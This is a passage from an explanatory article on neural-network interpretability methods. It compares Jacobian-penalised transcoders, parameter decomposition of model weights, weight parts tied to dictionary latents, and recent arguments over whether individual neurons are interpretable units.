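A small example shows how the penalty can recover the model's own units. Suppose a layer applies a ReLU to each of two coordinates. One pair of dictionaries has directions along the axes and another has directions along the diagonals, and both pairs can reconstruct the layer's input and output exactly. For the input $(3,1)$, the layer changes nothing, so each input latent affects only its counterpart in the output, and the slopes add up to 2 for both pairs. For $(3,-1)$, the layer returns $(3,0)$. The axis dictionaries then have a single link with a slope of 1, while the diagonal ones have four links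 with slopes of size 0.5, which add up to 2. The penalty is lower for the axis dictionaries only because the layer did something nonlinear to the second input. A layer that only rotates its input has no such inputs, so the objection to transcoders applies here too.

In Pythia models, the penalty made the Jacobian much sparser, while reconstruction got only slightly worse and auto-interpretability scores hardly changed. A slope describes only the effect of small changes, so Farnik and colleagues also tested a larger one by lowering input latents, whose median strength was 2.5, by 1. The slope predicted the size of the resulting change almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs of input and output latents.

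They then repeated the analysis on models with re-initialised weights, because Heap and colleagues had obtained high scores from random transformers. Links were sparser in the trained model for both kinds of dictionary, though only slightly for ordinary autoencoders. The Jacobian penalty improved sparsity much more in the trained model than in the random one.

This is better evidence about computation than a comparison of descriptions, because the links depend on the MLP's weights. It also suggests that ordinary latents match the computation only slightly. However, Farnik and colleagues counted entries above fixed thresholds, and re-initialising a model also changes the scale of its weights, which could account for some of the difference. The method also covers only one MLP at a time, and its loss does not depend on what later layers do with the output.

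### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits the model's own weights into parts, in the hope that each part does one job, rather than fitting a new function to the model. Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in January 2025 as attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each of their parts was as large as the whole network, so the method needed a great deal of compute. Later that year, stochastic parameter decomposition replaced these parts with rank-one matrices. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues added an adversarial test and applied the method to a complete small language model.

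A rank-one matrix $UV^{\top}$ reads the input along one direction, $V$, and writes the result along another, $U$. The method writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c U_cV_c^{\top} + \Delta ,$$

where $\Delta$ is whatever the parts leave over. The parts must meet four requirements:

- They sum to the original weights, with $\Delta$ as small as possible.
- As few as possible are needed on any one input.
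- Those that aren't needed can be removed, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
- Each part is simple.

A second network estimates the importance $g_c$ of each part for each token, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (needed in full). Training then multiplies every part by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, and $\Delta$ by a number between 0 and 1, and compares the model's predictions before and after. The complete loss has five terms:

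$$\beta_1 D_{\text{worst}} + \beta_2 D_{\text{random}} + \beta_3\sum g_c^{\,p} + \beta_4\sum g_c^{\,p}\log_2\!\Big(1+\sum g_c^{\,p}\Big) + \beta_5\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the change in predictions when a search chooses the most damaging multipliers, and the second is the change when the multipliers are random. The third counts the parts that each token needs. The fourth, whose inner sum runs over all tokens in a batch, encourages the method to separate jobs that would fit into one rank-one matrix. A part needed on 100 tokens adds $100\log_2 101$, or about 666, to this term, while two parts needed on 50 tokens each add about 567 in total.

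The third requirement does most to exclude features that come only from the data. Consider a layer that passes colour and shape on unchanged, and suppose later layers use both. A "red square" part that only red squares need would have to contribute nothing for the other three objects, since otherwise removing it would change their output. But as vectors,

$$\text{red square} = \text{blue square} + \text{red circle} - \text{blue circle} .$$

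A matrix that sends the three objects on the right to zero must also send the red square to zero. No part can therefore act on the red square alone, and the best decomposition has a separate part for each colour and each shape. Ordinary dictionaries learn the "red square" latent because their loss does not penalise it for overlapping with the other objects.

### Results from a small language model

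The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 non-embedding weight matrices into up to 38,912 parts. About 10,000 of these were ever used, with an average of 205 needed per token. The table gives the model's prediction loss with different parts left on and without $\Delta$. The last column gives the share of the original training that produces a model with the same loss.

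| Parts left on | Prediction loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

When the 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 replaced a single layer, the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The figures above are therefore respectable for a whole model, though a far smaller one. They also imply that the parts the method marks as needed on a token leave out much of what the model computes.

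When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders for the same model, the number in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size. This is good evidence that the parts come from the model rather than from the researcher's choice of dictionary size.

Agreement between runs is weaker. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports average best-match similarities of only about 0.5 between two decompositions of this model. Some of the disagreement may be harmless. A map that copies a plane unchanged is the sum of two rank-one parts along any two perpendicular directions, so different runs can produce different pairs and still describe the same map. But this also means an individual part is not always a unit of the model.

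The decomposition passed the adversarial test only when the search was short. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging multipliers, 25 after 160 steps, and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts therefore change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be the wrong aim, because a search can always add up small amounts of interference from unused weights. They acknowledge that they don't know how much robustness is enough.

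Even an imperfect adversarial test can catch mistakes that a simpler one misses. Given "< u , v", the model assigned the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing a group of attention parts in layer 1 lowered this to 0.015. Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the same parts from their circuit for this prediction. With the unneeded parts switched off, the probability stayed close to 1, as if the attention parts did nothing. It fell to 0.021, close to the original model's 0.015, when the unneeded parts were set to their most damaging values.

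Some parts also described computations that spanned several components of the model. In layer 1, one query part and one key part, both needed on more than 96% of tokens, directed attention to recent tokens in several attention heads. Removing the query part greatly reduced that attention, while removing most others had little effect.

Editing gave more modest results. Bushnaq and colleagues made the model complete emoticons with "o", as in a surprised face, by changing the direction that one part writes. They had chosen this task because a few parts seemed to handle it exclusively, but a conventional fine-tuning method with 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

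Vigouroux and Sharkey's edit is a harder test of whether parts match the model's mechanisms. In a 12-layer model, they isolated parts specific to the Python phrases "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". In each of two pairs of parts, they swapped the directions that the parts write. The model then gave each phrase the other's completion, with little change on other text. Training had not optimised the parts for swapping, and they tried only these two pairs.

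### How the text gets back in

Parameter decomposition still needs text to determine which parts each input needs. Suppose the fitting text contains only red squares and blue circles. The equation that ruled out a "red square" part no longer applies, because two of its objects never occur. Each object can now have its own part, so each input needs one part instead of two. The leftover matrix sends both objects to zero, so removing it changes nothing and the decomposition passes the adversarial test. Yet the model's later layers may use colour and shape separately.

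Vigouroux and Sharkey found merging of this kind in a real model. Their method decomposes only the weights that matter for chosen inputs and leaves the rest in $\Delta$. For the numpy and pandas prompts, it found 77 parts in the four-layer model, while the decomposition fitted to general text used 1,708 on the same prompts. They attribute at least part of the gap to the merging of parts that are always active together on such narrow data. Different runs agreed strongly, so the parts in this case were reproducible even though they depended heavily on the choice of inputs.

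The penalty on needed parts can also make the decomposition miss mechanisms. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to copy a token through two attention layers, either of which could do the task alone, and the decomposition missed many of the attention parts. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in a decomposition for CSS, the language that styles web pages.

Text can still shape a parameter decomposition, but more narrowly than it shapes a dictionary. Correlations in the text can merge parts that are separate in the model, and redundancy can leave parts out. A regularity in the text that the weights don't use is much less likely to get its own part, because the parts have to add up to the weights and still work when others are removed.

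A different 2026 method gives activations a larger role on purpose. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions and that the weights alone don't show which one the model uses. They therefore tie each part to one latent of a sparse dictionary for the residual stream. With $r$ for the residual-stream activations, training minimises

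$$\Big\lVert Wx - \sum_c g_c\,(V_c^{\top}x)\,U_c\Big\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert r - \hat r\rVert^2 ,$$

where $g_c$ is 1 when latent $c$ is active and 0 otherwise. The loss involves only the matrix's own output, not the model's final predictions, which makes the method easier to apply to large models.

They ran an intruder test on one matrix in each of three models. A language model is given four examples on which a part is active and one from another part, and has to pick the odd one out. Chance accuracy is 0.20.

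| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts tied to latents | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder, read as weight parts | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial decomposition | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The adversarial method was at or near chance on the two larger models, which raises serious doubt about whether it scales. But the other tests in the comparison give an advantage to parts tied to activations. Cao and colleagues measured whether a part's meaning matched a latent of a separately trained autoencoder, and whether removing parts changed chosen latents more than other latents. In Qwen-3-8B, removing parts chosen for one latent was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones, compared with 0.9 times for the adversarial method. If the autoencoder's latents describe the data rather than the model, parts that match them well may do the same.

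Their objective also has the same weakness as a transcoder's. If $W$ is a rotation, a sparse code for its input gives an equally good code for its output, and no term in the loss depends on later layers. Cao and colleagues left out the requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects on their scores. That requirement excluded the "red square" part.

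Their best evidence about computation comes from decomposing all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small. They recovered parts that match the known steps of the two-name task, such as detecting a repeated name. Removing one pair of query and key parts from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern expected from the known circuit.

Researchers still need real text to tell which connections between features a model uses. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes connections that look strong in the weights but are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. These connections arise because all features share the limited dimensions of the residual stream. For example, two features that never occur together on real text can still have a large weight between them.

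### Single neurons again

Unlike the units in every method so far, neurons need no fitting, because the model's architecture defines them. An MLP applies its nonlinearity to each hidden coordinate separately, which distinguishes those coordinates from any other set of axes. For $h = (1,-1)$, a ReLU returns $(1,0)$. If we rotate $h$ counterclockwise by 45 degrees, apply the ReLU and rotate back, we get $(1,-1)$ instead. The residual stream has no comparable step that singles out its axes.

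Researchers turned to dictionaries because individual neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Several results from 2026 challenge this reasoning. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder latents do, and uses the neurons to trace circuits. Marks and colleagues had found that, for verb agreement, circuits built from neurons needed many times more nodes than circuits built from autoencoder latents.

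In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. In many current models a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats the two signs as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. By contrast, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model had scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

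According to Cammarata, most neurons that seem to detect a mixture of things began by detecting one thing and expanded from there. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also revisits InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret. With an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

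Cammarata notes that the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as one thing. Someone who sees only the final neuron might reasonably count "iy" and "do it yourself" as two things. The neuron's training history explains how they came together, but it doesn't show that later layers process them as one.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, examined what neurons contribute to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promoted "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in a prompt about who wrote one of the Gospels. An automatically generated description of the neuron's inputs didn't mention John. A neuron's inputs can therefore look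 unrelated even when its effect on the output is consistent.

They also tested their account by switching neurons off and by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which generally represented related concepts, so a readable neuron is not necessarily a complete step in a computation.

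The sparsity of neurons is also less impressive in absolute numbers than as a percentage. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, calls neurons sparse, easy to describe and predictable. The test used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected MLPs raised the loss by 2.9%, with one always-active MLP left intact. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

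If neurons turn out to be adequate units, that would settle the part of the dispute about the method. Two researchers studying the same model would have the same neurons, whatever their random seed, dictionary size or fitting text. Removing a neuron would also leave no reconstruction error to explain. But the labels would still come from text, and some neurons in a random network will also respond to particular words. Descriptions of neurons therefore need the same comparison with random networks as descriptions of latents do.

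A fixed basis also doesn't determine the right level of description. In the layer that computed $x^2$, the three neurons were real parts of the computation, but none of them computed a square. The next layer received only their weighted sum, so a researcher who described each neuron perfectly would still need the output weights to discover that the layer computed $x^2$.
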